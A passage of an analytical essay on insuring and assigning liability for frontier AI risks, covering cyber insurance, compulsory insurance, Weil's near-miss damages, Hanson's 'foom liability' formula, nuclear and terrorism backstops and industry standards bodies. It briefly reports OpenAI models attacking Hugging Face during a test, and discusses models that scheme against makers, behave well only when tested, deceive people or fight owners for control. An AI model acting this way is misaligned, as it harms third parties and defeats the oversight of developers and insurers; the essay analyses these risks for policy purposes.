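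The laws cut the share of uninsured drivers by 2.4 percentage points, from a base of 12.9 per cent. Cohen and Dehejia used the laws to separate the effect of insurance from other differences between states. They estimated that each percentage-point fall in that share increased road deaths by about 2 per cent.

The total effect of the laws on deaths was much less clear. Cohen and Dehejia's estimate changed sign depending on which years they included and whether they accounted for enforcement. They attribute this to newly insured drivers taking less care while those who stayed uninsured, now illegally, took more. They argue that this second group would, if anything, make their 2 per cent estimate too low. That may be right, but the 2 per cent figure still depends on an assumption about how the laws worked, so it is less secure than the Michigan result. *On the Road Again*, a later study covering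 1982 to 2006, found higher death rates where states had raised the minimum amount of cover. Cohen and Dehejia don't conclude that compulsory insurance is a mistake, because it also gets victims paid.

The results for petrol stations and drivers are compatible. Station owners had cover before and after Michigan's change but began to pay according to risk, whereas the drivers went from having no insurance to having some. An insurer can also check a tank's age and walls from a form, but can't easily tell whether a driver is paying attention. Some of an AI developer's precautions are easy to check and others are hard. An insurer could check whether the machines used for hacking tests have an internet connection, but it would struggle to tell whether the safety team had enough time to do its work properly.

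### Cyber insurance

Cyber insurance, which covers the costs of hacking and data theft, is the nearest precedent for AI and the most disappointing. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) traces it to a 2002 California law that required companies to tell people when their personal data had been stolen. People who learned of a theft could sue, so companies wanted insurance against the lawsuits. In a 2015 survey, companies' legal costs after a breach averaged $1.07 million, more than they spent on investigating the breach.

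In October 2012 the Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to discuss how to help the cyber-insurance market grow. Officials and companies hoped that insurers would learn from past claims which defences worked and give discounts to clients who adopted them. Insurers could update their policies every year, while the government might take many years to pass one regulation. People who distrust regulators now hope for much the same from AI insurance.

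The market did grow, but most insurers never learned to reward good security. A large company's network contains many kinds of software and hardware, and finding the weak points takes expert testing. Insurers mostly sent long questionnaires instead, asking whether the client encrypted its data, used multi-factor authentication and kept its software up to date. A client could truthfully answer yes to every question and still be easy to hack, because it had encrypted the data badly or forgotten some old accounts.

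Because insurers couldn't tell good security from bad, most based their prices on a client's revenue and industry. A hospital that spent millions on better defences would pay about the same as a careless hospital of the same size.

In 2019 and 2020 insurers faced a sudden rise in claims for ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. According to state insurance commissioners, the loss ratio (the share of premiums paid out in claims) among the largest American cyber insurers rose from about 45 per cent in 2019 to about 67 per cent in 2020. Insurers usually aim for 40 to 60 per cent. Schwarcz and Wolff take the steep premium increases that followed as a sign of how little insurers had understood about predicting or preventing these attacks.

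Trout blames the pandemic for the losses and points out that loss ratios have since returned to normal. The pandemic can't be the whole explanation, because claims began rising in 2019. But he is right that cyber insurance has usually made money. In 2017 the worldwide WannaCry and NotPetya attacks cost insurers about $3 billion, yet the loss ratio for cyber policies that year was only 32.4 per cent. An insurer can evidently predict its clients' total losses quite well without knowing which clients are careful, and it can stay profitable by excluding the worst disasters.

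Some insurers may have made cybersecurity worse. After a cyberattack, an insurer often supplies a lawyer. The lawyer may stop investigators from sharing their findings with the client, because a written report could help someone prove negligence. The client is then safer from lawsuits but doesn't learn how the hackers got in. Avraham and Porat add that when insurers pay ransoms, hackers can use the money for more attacks.

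Cyber insurers have improved since then. Trout reports that they now scan clients' systems continuously for weaknesses instead of relying on an annual form, and that they agree on requiring certain protections, including multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits nervous insurers with helping to make such authentication standard. These changes are encouraging, but they took about two decades. No study like Yin and colleagues' work on fuel tanks has yet been done for cyber insurance, so it is unclear how many attacks the new requirements have prevented.

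### Will AI insurance go the same way?

Schwarcz and Wolff think AI companies would probably respond to greater liability by buying insurance, as retailers did after the California law. How much liability makes AI safer would then depend on what insurers do. Trout thinks this may give insurers too large a role. The biggest companies could use a captive, a subsidiary that insures only its own parent, as Google and Microsoft already do for other risks. A captive is not independent enough to restrain the company that owns it, so he would not let captives satisfy an insurance requirement.

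Schwarcz and Wolff also argue that insurers can't learn enough about AI risks to price them. Few companies publicise their failures, and last year's incidents may be little help in predicting the risks of next year's models. Trout replies that every new risk lacks a history, and that insurers can test an AI system cheaply by attacking it themselves, which nobody can do with a nuclear reactor. Even without such tests, he says, nuclear insurers in the 1970s put the chance of a serious incident at about 1 in 400 for each year a reactor ran. By his account, that proved roughly right, while a government report had put the chance at 1 in 20,000.

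Testing helps with known dangers, but Trout concedes that AI would be harder to insure if models schemed against their makers. A model that behaves well only when tested would deceive the insurer as well as its makers. Better incident data would help insurers, but California's confidentiality rules may keep them from seeing the reports developers must file there.

Insurers would also have to assess each developer's precautions. Schwarcz and Wolff think this is even harder than assessing a company's network, because developers don't agree on how to make their systems safe. Few insurers have the expertise, and those competing for a fast-growing market won't want to pay for it. Trout suggests insurers could begin by requiring a few sound precautions, as cyber insurers eventually did, without calculating what each is worth.

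Trout would prefer the developers to form a mutual, an insurer that its own clients own. Developers could lend engineers to it, and each would have a reason to watch the others because it would help pay for their accidents. Trout says mutuals account for nearly all the best-known cases of insurers acting as regulators. He argues that a mutual would be protected against capture because no single developer would control the board. But the developers would control it together, and they would share an interest in paying victims as little as possible. An industry that runs its own standards body raises a similar concern.

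Schwarcz and Wolff conclude that insurers who can't judge precautions will again charge by size and sector, and developers will learn that safety work doesn't lower their premiums. Trout answers that even crude premiums discourage companies from doing too much of a risky activity, which is correct in principle. A flat premium of $5 million per operation would stop the hypothetical company from opening its second one, which would earn only $3 million a year, even if the insurer never looked at its precautions.

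A premium based on revenue is less useful when the danger arises before a product goes on sale. OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, which brought in no revenue. A revenue-based premium would have been the same if OpenAI had run ten times as many tests or had sealed off the test machines properly. An insurer would need to base the premium on something closer to the risk, such as the number and type of dangerous tests, and would then have to find out about those tests.

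Finally, Schwarcz and Wolff argue that a fault in one widely used AI model could produce claims from a large share of an insurer's clients at once, because most companies use models from the same few developers. Insurers try to avoid this kind of catastrophe by spreading their risks, so that one hurricane can't hit all their clients. Cyber insurers faced a similar problem with Windows and Amazon's cloud service, and responded by limiting how much cover they sold and excluding some of the worst cases, such as attacks by foreign states.

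Trout agrees that insurers will exclude AI catastrophes if they can, but he thinks these are the risks they would police best if they had to cover them. An insurer can learn from small claims as they come in, but it has to study a danger beforehand if a single accident could cost it billions. His main example is nuclear power, where insurers inspect plants and serious incidents have fallen by more than 90 per cent. But a powerful federal regulator also inspects those plants, so it is hard to tell how much of the improvement is due to the insurers.

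Schwarcz and Wolff want the government to require incident reports, audits and tests before harm occurs. They admit that regulators will find this hard for many of the same reasons insurers do. They don't want the federal government to wait as long on AI as it did on cyber security, where it took until 2022, a decade after the meeting on insurance, to pass a law requiring operators of critical infrastructure to report attacks.

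They have the better account of what insurers are likely to do if left alone. Trout is persuasive about what insurers could do under different rules, but legislators would have to make those rules, so his proposal is far from leaving safety to the market. He wants clearer liability and more disclosure. If developers don't form a mutual insurer voluntarily, he would consider requiring them to buy insurance and effectively forcing insurers to offer it.

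### When insurers make their clients safer

Even sceptics such as Abraham and Schwarcz accept that specialised insurers can be good at preventing losses. The evidence from these industries suggests that an insurer is most likely to make its clients safer under the following conditions:

- **The client is clearly liable.** Weil and Arnold make this point about AI, and strict liability helps because it leaves less for lawyers to argue about. American states made employers responsible for workplace injuries regardless of fault in the 1910s. Insurers sent in safety engineers, and injury rates halved between 1926 and 1945, although factories were also modernising.
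- **The client has to buy cover from an independent insurer.** Otherwise the most dangerous firms can go without, as boiler owners did, or insure themselves through a captive.
- **The insurer can see the precautions that matter.** It also has to keep checking, because a developer can change its model or its testing methods while the policy is in force.
- **The policy covers the danger in question.** A developer has no reason to satisfy its insurer about bioweapons if the policy excludes them.
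- **One client's accident could cost the insurer a great deal.** People in the industry told Trout that policies with limits above about $100 million get far more of an insurer's attention. Research on pollution insurance fits this, since cover for rare disasters such as oil spills seems to reduce them, while cover for small, frequent pollution has done little good and sometimes made it worse.
- **Rivals can't take the benefit of the insurer's safety work.** The insurer may be a mutual or the only one in its market, or insurers may share the cost of research, as they do for crash tests.
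- **Harm appears soon enough to affect the premium.** Workers breathed in asbestos in the 1950s and 1960s, but the great wave of lawsuits came decades later, when some of the firms responsible no longer existed and it was too late to charge them more.

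## Insuring AI companies, and losses too large to pay

Most insurers are trying to avoid covering AI, and few are policing it the way Hartford's inspectors policed boilers. In 2026 more than 60 American property and casualty insurers applied to exclude AI from their policies, and CSIS reports that state insurance commissioners have approved over 80 per cent of such requests.

### What insurers sell in late 2026

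Many insurers use standard policy wording drafted by Verisk's ISO unit. *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Jergler, 2026) describes three versions of the unit's exclusion for generative AI. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury" (which includes defamation) arising from generative AI. One narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury, and the other only for injuries and damage from a client's products and completed work. One insurer, W.R. Berkley, proposed to exclude claims over "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a defendant could lose its cover just because the plaintiff alleged that AI was involved.

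Insurers with permission to use an exclusion may choose not to. AIG, for example, obtained the option but says it has no plans to adopt it. Older policies often cover AI because nobody thought to mention it. Insurers call this silent cover, and they have never charged for it. In a July report written with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) estimated that silent cover accounts for more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents (systems that carry out tasks by themselves). Verisk confirmed the same month that it was drafting an exclusion for agents too.

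A few insurers sell policies specifically for AI. Since 2018 Munich Re has offered policies that pay if a model falls short of an accuracy target agreed with the client. Armilla covers invented answers, poor performance and breaches of regulations, up to $25 million per client. Testudo, which started selling policies in January 2026, covers businesses against lawsuits over their use of generative AI. AIUC offers up to $50 million in cover. These sums are useful to a business whose chatbot misquotes a price, but tiny compared with the claims that frontier developers face.

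### A standard, an audit and a policy

AIUC, which employs Trout, has gone furthest in combining insurance with the other private mechanisms. In 2025 it published AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents with requirements in six areas: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and society. An accredited outside auditor checks a company's controls, and testers try to make the agent leak data, invent facts or act without permission. The first accredited auditor was Schellman, an established cybersecurity assessor. A certificate lasts a year, and the company must repeat the technical tests at least every quarter.

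The holders include UiPath, which sells software that automates office work, and ElevenLabs, which makes voice agents. ElevenLabs has also bought insurance from AIUC. The scheme supplies a rule, a check on whether the client follows it, and money if something still goes wrong. If AIUC loses money on bad clients, it has a reason to keep the standard rigorous. The strength of that reason depends on how much of each loss AIUC bears rather than passes to other insurers.

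AIUC-1 is for businesses that sell or use agents. Its requirements on society include guarding against the use of those agents for cyberattacks or weapons, but a certificate for a customer-service agent reveals little about how the developer of the underlying model runs its hacking tests. A $50 million insurance policy would also make little difference to a developer deciding whether to train a more dangerous model.

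### The developers' own insurance

OpenAI has reportedly obtained up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks, according to CSIS. Sellers (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors. Both companies have reportedly considered captives, or in-house insurers, which Trout would not accept as a substitute for independent cover.

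Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document an American company publishes before selling shares to the public, on 26 October. The company warned investors that its insurance policies "may not provide sufficient coverage" for the liabilities that AI incidents could create (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). It added that one insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

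Lawyers put every risk they can think of into these filings, partly because shareholders can sue over omissions, so the warning doesn't mean that Anthropic expects a catastrophe. But Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon, which arranged OpenAI's cover, also says the insurance industry does not yet have enough capacity for the companies that make frontier models.

### A company that cannot pay

The hypothetical company from earlier sections can spend $2 million a year to cut the chance of a $5 billion accident from 2 in 1,000 to 1 in 1,000. Suppose it has only $1 billion. It can't lose more than that, so the precaution saves it $1 million a year (0.001 × $1 billion) instead of $5 million. It therefore skips the precaution, leaving the public with $5 million a year of expected harm that $2 million would have prevented.

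Now suppose the law requires the company to carry $3 billion of liability insurance, and the insurer can see whether the company has taken the precaution. If we ignore the insurer's costs and profit, the yearly premium would be $6 million without the precaution and $3 million with it.

| Expected yearly cost to the company | Without the precaution | With the precaution |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance, $1 billion of assets | $2 million | $3 million |
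| $3 billion of cover, priced by risk | $8 million | $6 million |
| $3 billion of cover, same price for everyone | $8 million | $9 million |

The insured company's expected costs include the possible loss of its own $1 billion, because the damages exceed the policy limit. With risk-based pricing, the company is now $2 million better off taking the precaution. Victims of an accident would also recover $4 billion instead of $1 billion.

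In the bottom row, the insurer charges everyone $6 million because it can't tell careful clients from careless ones. Victims are still better off, but the company goes back to skipping the precaution. For smaller accidents, flat pricing is worse than no insurance. An uninsured company would have to pay for a $1 billion accident itself, but an insured one could pass the whole bill to its insurer without paying a higher premium for its carelessness. Shavell warned that compulsory insurance weakens incentives in such cases.

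A company can also deliberately make itself judgment-proof by moving a dangerous activity into a subsidiary with little money. Expecting a government rescue has a similar effect, because the company's owners would not bear the full loss. Trout calls this "charity hazard" and asks whether frontier AI developers are becoming too big to fail.

The largest developers are far richer than the hypothetical company. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's money on hand at $131 billion. A $5 billion judgment would hurt such a company but not bankrupt it.

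Victims of a catastrophe might not be able to collect all of that money. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic has committed to spend roughly $800 billion on computing power, so victims might have to compete with its suppliers for payment. Even so, Anthropic's own money would cover much more of the victims' losses than any insurance policy it could buy today.

The usual argument for compulsory insurance therefore applies best to smaller developers, which could cause billions of dollars of damage but have much less to pay with. Losses too large for the largest developers to pay are probably too large for insurers as well. Insurance could still improve the largest developers' behaviour in other ways, such as by correcting overconfidence. Trout expects the founders of young technology companies to be overconfident, and they may underestimate the risk of a disaster even when they could afford to pay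 for it.

### Weil's case for compulsory insurance

In July 2026 Weil proposed that Congress require frontier developers to insure against the harm they do to others. He was responding partly to plans for licensed private verifiers, who he thinks would be too lenient with the developers who pay them. Weil would give the verifiers' job to insurers, who lose their own money when they misjudge a risk. Insurers could hire the same specialists that verifiers would, or pay an independent firm to test the models.

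Under his plan, the government would set the minimum cover for different circumstances and check that insurers could pay claims. It wouldn't have to decide which models were safe. That would suit someone who thinks officials know too little, although setting the minimum sensibly would still require some idea of how much damage a model could do.

Insurers doubt that they can price the risk. Analysts at the broker Gallagher Re wrote that insurers are left to "price uncertainty rather than risk". In 2025 the Geneva Association, the insurance industry's think tank, assessed generative AI against nine standard criteria for an insurable risk and found that it failed three outright. Two problems are that insurers can't see how clients use AI and that past losses vary widely, from the 812 Canadian dollars that Air Canada paid over its chatbot's false information to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement.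 Restricted releases make the risk harder to assess, since underwriters could not properly assess Anthropic's Mythos model without access to it.

Weil replies that insurers can set a price for covering a disaster without knowing how likely it is. They insured satellites before there was any record of satellite losses, and nuclear reactors before one had melted down. For AI, they could look at how much computing power a developer used in training, how its models did in safety tests and how widely it deployed them. If insurers were still unsure, they would charge more, and the developer could save money by letting them see more.

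He argues convincingly that insurers could set a price, but premiums improve safety most when they fall for clients who take useful precautions. In the example, if an insurer added $20 million to everyone's premium for uncertainty, the company would have no more reason to buy the $2 million precaution. The record of cyber insurance suggests that competing insurers may settle for this kind of crude pricing.

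AI also changes faster than most insured risks. Weil points out that commercial liability policies usually last only a year and cover a company's operations as a whole. A developer wouldn't need a new policy for every update, but the insurer would reassess the risk before a new frontier training run or before the developer released a model for anyone to download.

Insurers' limited capacity is a harder problem. The $3 billion in the example is ten times the cover that OpenAI reportedly has. The sum is plausible, since a single large company can buy billions of dollars of property insurance, but that market took a long time to develop. Insurers also fear that one faulty model could cause many claims at once, which is likely to slow the growth of AI insurance.

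If legislators required more insurance than anyone would sell, they would in effect ban frontier development and let a handful of insurers decide when it could restart. Requiring only what insurers offer now would have little effect on the largest developers. A minimum that started low and rose on a published timetable would give investors time to put up the money, though it would do little about models released in the meantime.

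Critics also worry about the expense. Weil answers that an industry raising tens of billions of dollars for computing power can afford premiums, and that developers who can't afford to insure a dangerous practice ought to change it. That is a fair answer if the premium reflects the danger, but insurers also charge for tying up capital. If investors wanted 2 per cent a year for putting $3 billion at risk, the cover would cost at least $60 million a year, ten times the expected claims in the example. Anthropic could easily pay that, but it would be a serious burden for a company with $1 billion in assets. Requiring insurance could therefore protect the largest firms from competition, as some people fear other AI rules will.

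Weil accepts that insurance won't push developers to reduce the most extreme risks. An insurer couldn't pay a multi-trillion-dollar claim, so it would have little reason to charge for the risk of one. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep some public oversight of the dangers that premiums leave out. He also expects much of the security that prevents ordinary accidents to help against catastrophes. For example, better containment might have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, and it would also matter in a much worse escape.

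Trout prefers to require insurance for catastrophic risks, which insurers most want to exclude, and leave routine risks to the market. He argues that insurers can help most where customers put little pressure on companies to be careful and people tend to underestimate the danger. Weil's version would be easier to start, because insurers already sell policies for smaller AI losses.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

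No insurer or developer could pay for a $10 trillion catastrophe. (Weil cites an estimate that COVID-19 cost the United States $16 trillion.) Weil therefore wants courts to make developers pay punitive damages when a smaller accident reveals a risk of catastrophe. Courts would base the damages on the disaster the developer's practices might have caused.

Suppose a practice has a 1 in 100 chance each year of causing a $50 million accident, and a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $10 trillion catastrophe. The expected harm is $500,000 a year from the accident and $100 million a year from the catastrophe. The developer can largely ignore the expected harm from the catastrophe, because nobody could make the company pay afterward.

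To charge the developer that $100 million a year, courts have to collect it through the accidents. Since an accident happens on average once in 100 years, each one has to bear 100 years' worth of the catastrophic risk:

punitive damages = (probability of catastrophe × loss) ÷ probability of accident

= $100 million ÷ 0.01 = $10 billion

The practice causes one catastrophe for every 1,000 accidents, so each accident's share of the $10 trillion is $10 billion. The developer would now expect to pay $100.5 million a year for the practice instead of $500,000, and would have good reason to look for a safer one. But it has to be able to pay the $10 billion. Anthropic could, but a company with $1 billion could not. Insurance might not help, because California and some other states don't let companies insure against punitive damages.

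American constitutional law is a bigger obstacle. The award in the example is 200 times the victim's loss. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court rejected punitive damages of 145 times the loss and said that few awards above a single-digit multiple would satisfy the Constitution. An award of nine times the $50 million loss would be $450 million, less than a twentieth of what the formula requires.

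The Court has sometimes allowed higher multiples when the defendant could have done much more harm than it did. In *TXO v. Alliance Resources* (1993), it upheld $10 million in punitive damages for an actual loss of $19,000, partly because the defendant's scheme might have cost the victim millions. This gives Weil only limited support, because the Court explained in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that the potential harm in such cases was harm to the plaintiff. It also ruled that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a defendant directly for injuring people outside the lawsuit. A hospital that suffered a $50 million break-in could therefore cite the greater harm it might have suffered itself, but not most of the harm from a $10 trillion catastrophe, since nearly all of that would fall on other people.

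A state law endorsing near-miss damages wouldn't remove these limits, because they come from the federal Constitution. Legislators could instead create a fine, payable to the government, for practices that risk a catastrophe. The constitutional test for fines is different, though it also forbids grossly disproportionate ones. An official would normally have to bring the case and choose the penalty, which would give the state the discretion that many supporters of liability want to avoid.

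Courts would also have trouble setting the amount. The right award is $1 billion if the practice causes one catastrophe for every 10,000 accidents, but $100 billion if it causes one for every 100. Experts could easily disagree by that much, and the jury would have no past catastrophes to check their estimates against. Any estimate might still be better than treating the risk as zero, as courts do now, but a developer that can't predict the award within a factor of 100 can't easily use it to decide how much to spend on safety.

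The developer might also prevent the accidents without preventing the catastrophe. Suppose it could spend $5 million a year on a filter that stops the $50 million accidents but does nothing about the $10 trillion risk. The filter would save it $100.5 million a year in expected damages. The public would avoid $500,000 a year of ordinary harm but still bear $100 million a year of catastrophic risk, and it would no longer have the accidents as its only warning. The developer would also be tempted to hide accidents, since that too could save it the damages.

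This worry is strongest when small and large accidents have different causes. If both happen because a model escapes from a badly sealed test, sealing the test properly prevents both. Weil earlier suggested reserving the largest awards for the accidents whose prevention would most reduce the catastrophic risk. That is the right principle, but a court could apply it only if it understood how the smaller accidents were connected to the catastrophic risk.

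The Hugging Face attack is the kind of near miss Weil has in mind. According to CSIS, Hugging Face asked OpenAI for a full log of what its models did and $100 million of computing power to defend the wider community, and OpenAI had not agreed by early September. A court applying his formula might award far more, but under present law Hugging Face would struggle to recover even its clean-up costs.

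### Hanson's alternative

The economist Robin Hanson offered a simpler formula in *Foom Liability* (2023). "Foom" is slang for the scenario in which an AI system improves itself so quickly that its owners lose control. Hanson thinks this is unlikely, but proposed a liability rule that people who disagree about its likelihood could accept. Owners would be strictly liable for harms that resemble it, and would owe

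D = (M + H) × F^N

where D is the damages, H is the harm and M is a fixed sum added to it. F is a multiplier greater than 1, and N is the number of warning signs that contributed to the harm. Hanson listed eight of these signs. The system improves itself, acts as an agent, has a wide range of tasks, deceives people intentionally, changes its values greatly, fights its owners for control of itself or steals other people's property, or its owner monitors it negligently.

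Suppose legislators set M at $10 million and F at 2. If a model did $1 million of damage and four of the signs contributed, its owner would owe ($10 million + $1 million) × 2^4, or $176 million. With none of the signs, it would owe $11 million. Because M is fixed, the owner would owe at least $10 million even for a break-in that did almost no damage.

The court would have to decide which warning signs were present, which would be difficult but possible with logs and witnesses. It wouldn't have to estimate the size or probability of a catastrophe, as it would under Weil's rule. Hanson's rule also gives developers a reason to remove the warning signs. A developer that made its model less deceptive would owe less for any accident that still happened, but making accidents rarer without removing any warning signs wouldn't reduce what it owed for each one.

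The formula is simple, but its numbers are arbitrary. Nothing ties M or F to the actual risk, and legislators would have to choose them under lobbying from developers. The list also fits only one kind of disaster. A terrorist who used an obedient chatbot to design a virus could kill millions of people without triggering most of the signs on it. A multiplier of 16 would also run into the same Supreme Court rulings as Weil's awards.

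### Nuclear power's shared bill

Congress faced a similar problem with nuclear power in the 1950s, when private insurers would not fully cover a major reactor accident. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 created layers of coverage, a system Congress has since revised and extended to 2065.

The operator of each large nuclear plant must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators of all the country's large reactors share the excess, paying up to about $158 million per reactor in instalments of roughly $25 million a year. With about 95 reactors and a small surcharge for legal costs, the insurance and the shared payments together provide about $16 billion. Operators owe nothing beyond that, although Congress has promised to consider what else to do for the victims. Insurers paid about $71 million after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and no accident has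 yet cost enough to require the shared payments.

Weil suggests copying this arrangement for AI, so that every frontier developer would pay part of the damages from a catastrophe caused by any one of them. If five developers each owed up to $20 billion, up to $100 billion would be available to compensate victims. Each developer would also have a reason to care about its rivals' safety practices, because a rival's carelessness could cost it up to $20 billion.

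An AI version would need several changes. A reactor owner who causes an accident owes the same share per reactor as every other owner, which is tolerable in an industry where a federal agency inspects every plant. An AI developer at fault should have to use up its own assets before anyone else pays. Otherwise it could take risks knowing that its rivals would cover part of the losses.

Someone would also have to decide which companies belong to the pool and which of them caused the accident. CSIS points out that officials know where every reactor is, while businesses have built AI models into millions of processes. A release of radiation would clearly have come from a reactor, but investigators might never establish whose model carried out a cyberattack, or might trace the attack to a Chinese model whose developer had paid nothing into the pool.

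Trout finds that insurers can improve safety most when the law makes one party liable regardless of fault, as it largely does for nuclear power. For AI, that would mean deciding in advance that the developer pays, not the business using its model. Victims would know whom to sue, but the business would have less reason to use the model carefully.

The liability cap is the most questionable part to copy. It made sense for utilities that would otherwise have refused to build reactors, but frontier developers are already building without one. If Congress capped the industry's liability for a catastrophe at $100 billion, Anthropic could owe less than the $131 billion it had on hand in October, and the cap would weaken the incentive that liability is meant to create.

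### The terrorism backstop

A backstop is a promise to pay losses above what private insurers can bear. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and Congress responded with the Terrorism Risk Insurance Act of 2002. The act requires insurers to offer terrorism cover to commercial clients, and the government shares the largest losses. Congress last extended the act in 2019, and it now runs to the end of 2027.

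The government pays only if the Treasury secretary certifies an act of terrorism and the industry's losses exceed $200 million. Each insurer first pays a deductible equal to 20 per cent of its previous year's premiums in the relevant kinds of insurance. The government then pays 80 per cent of the rest and the insurer 20 per cent. An insurer with $10 billion of premiums and $12 billion of claims would pay the first $2 billion and a fifth of the remaining $10 billion, leaving the government with $8 billion. The Treasury can later recover some of the money through a surcharge on policies. It has never certified an attack.

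| | Price-Anderson Act | Terrorism Risk Insurance Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays first? | The plant's insurers, up to $500 million | Each insurer, up to 20 per cent of its premiums |
| Who pays next? | All large reactors, up to about $158 million each | The government pays 80 per cent and insurers 20 per cent |
| Where does the duty to pay stop? | About $16 billion per accident | $100 billion a year |
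| What happens above that? | Congress decides | Congress decides |

The federal terrorism insurance programme would not pay for most AI accidents. It covers only attacks by people trying to coerce the public or influence the government, so an accident in which a model broke out of a test wouldn't qualify, however much damage it did. CSIS recommends that Congress prepare a separate backstop for catastrophic AI losses. Insurers would bear losses up to an industry-wide threshold, and the government would help with losses above it once an official had certified the event.

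Terrorism is a misleading model in one respect, because an AI developer can cause the accident it insures against. The owner of an office tower doesn't cause the attack that destroys it, so covering the loss makes an attack only slightly more likely. If the government promised to pay for the worst AI accidents for free, developers would have less reason to prevent them. Congress could reduce this problem by charging developers for the backstop according to their risk, but officials would then have to estimate that risk themselves, which compulsory insurance was supposed to make unnecessary.

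As part of the terrorism programme, the Treasury gives insurers hypothetical disasters, such as a cyberattack that shuts down several cloud-computing platforms, and asks what each would cost them. AI Frontiers' *We Don't Need to Wait for an AI Disaster* proposes doing the same for AI. This could be useful even without a promise of public money, because an insurer that had to estimate its losses from a model failing at thousands of clients on the same day might discover how much silent cover it had sold.

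## Private standards bodies

Courts and insurers both need to know what a careful developer does. Without a written standard, every jury and every underwriter has to work this out alone. A private standards body can write one, but it has no power of its own to make a company comply.

### How a standard acquires force

Most standards come from committees of volunteers, usually engineers whose employers have an interest in the result. The committee writes a draft, the standards body publishes it for comment, the committee responds to objections, and the members vote. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), whose members are national standards bodies, approves a draft if two-thirds of the countries active on the committee support it and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. The process commonly takes about three years, long enough for developers to replace their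 AI models several times. A handful of companies could agree on a standard in months, but fewer outsiders would get to object.

Companies follow a standard when others give them a reason to. Buyers may refuse to deal with uncertified companies, and Hadfield and Freedman suggest that governments and large firms use their purchasing rules to do this. Insurers may make the standard a condition of cover. Other companies in an industry body may shame or expel a member that falls short. Legislators may turn the standard into law, as American states and cities do with fire codes. The European Union's AI Act takes a middle course, under which a company that follows an officially recognised standard is presumed to have met the matching legal duty.

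Courts often treat a standard as evidence of reasonable care, but following one is not a complete defence. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), two tugs lost their barges in a gale because they had no working radio to receive the weather forecast. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but Judge Learned Hand held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. If the largest AI developers write their own standard, plaintiffs' lawyers will quote it against any developer that breaks it, which gives the developers a reason to both obey the standard and keep it undemanding.

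### Underwriters Laboratories

Supporters of private governance often cite Underwriters Laboratories (UL), whose mark appears on billions of products. It began in 1894 as the Underwriters' Electrical Bureau. Fire insurers backed it because electricity was new and dangerous, and they paid when buildings burned down. Weil argues that UL earned its authority during the decades when it answered to those insurers.

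Manufacturers now pay UL to test their products. Weil thinks this works despite the apparent conflict of interest, because the people who buy a toaster are usually the people a faulty one would injure. They want a mark they can trust, so a manufacturer gains little from a lenient test. Many American electrical codes and workplace rules also support UL by requiring certified equipment, and UL inspectors visit factories unannounced to check that the products still match the tested sample.

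A house fire can spread to the neighbours, but a buyer who protects her own house protects theirs too. Electric bicycles show what happens when the buyer's interests and the neighbours' overlap less. UL had a standard for their electrical systems by 2020, but many delivery riders in New York bought cheaper, uncertified batteries. Battery fires killed 18 people in the city in 2023, some of them residents of buildings where somebody else kept or repaired the bikes. The standard was good, but the city had to make sellers use it by banning the sale of uncertified bikes and batteries from September 2023.

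The overlap is even weaker with AI, because so many of the likely victims are third parties. A UL for AI would therefore need either the support of insurers who pay for its mistakes, as UL had at the start, or the kind of support New York gave UL.

### The nuclear operators

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, American utilities set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to police themselves. Roughly every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes engineers on loan from other plants. The team watches the staff at work and grades the plant from 1 to 5. INPO doesn't publish the grades, but its head has presented them at a private meeting of the utilities' chief executives, where the executive with the worst plant has to face peers whose business that plant endangers.

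Rees (1994), in *Hostages of Each Other*, says this system did much to transform the industry's safety. The title refers to the utilities' belief that another serious accident at any reactor could close the rest. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* uses Rees's scheme to sort the lessons of Three Mile Island into management involvement, shared norms, learning from experience and professionalism. These are all hard for an outside official to impose, which is a good argument for making peers responsible for them.

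But the peers had the federal Nuclear Regulatory Commission behind them. King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, report that INPO twice chose to show the commission its assessment of a plant. The commission then did its own inspections and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees called the commission the "regulatory gorilla in the closet". At Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania, INPO criticised the plant for years with little effect. The commission closed it in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's pressure worked much better after the closure, when it sent the owner's board a scathing report and the company's top executives soon left.

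The two bodies still work closely. They jointly prepared the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

Rees's evidence is a detailed history of one industry, with no comparison group. The commission tightened its own rules after 1979, so INPO's share of the improvement is as hard to isolate as the insurers'. Utilities also had less reason than most companies to keep secrets from each other, because regulation limited competition between them. A utility in Ohio lost no customers when its engineer showed a plant in Georgia how to avoid a valve failure, but OpenAI might lose some if one of its engineers explained a new safety technique to Google.

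### Responsible Care

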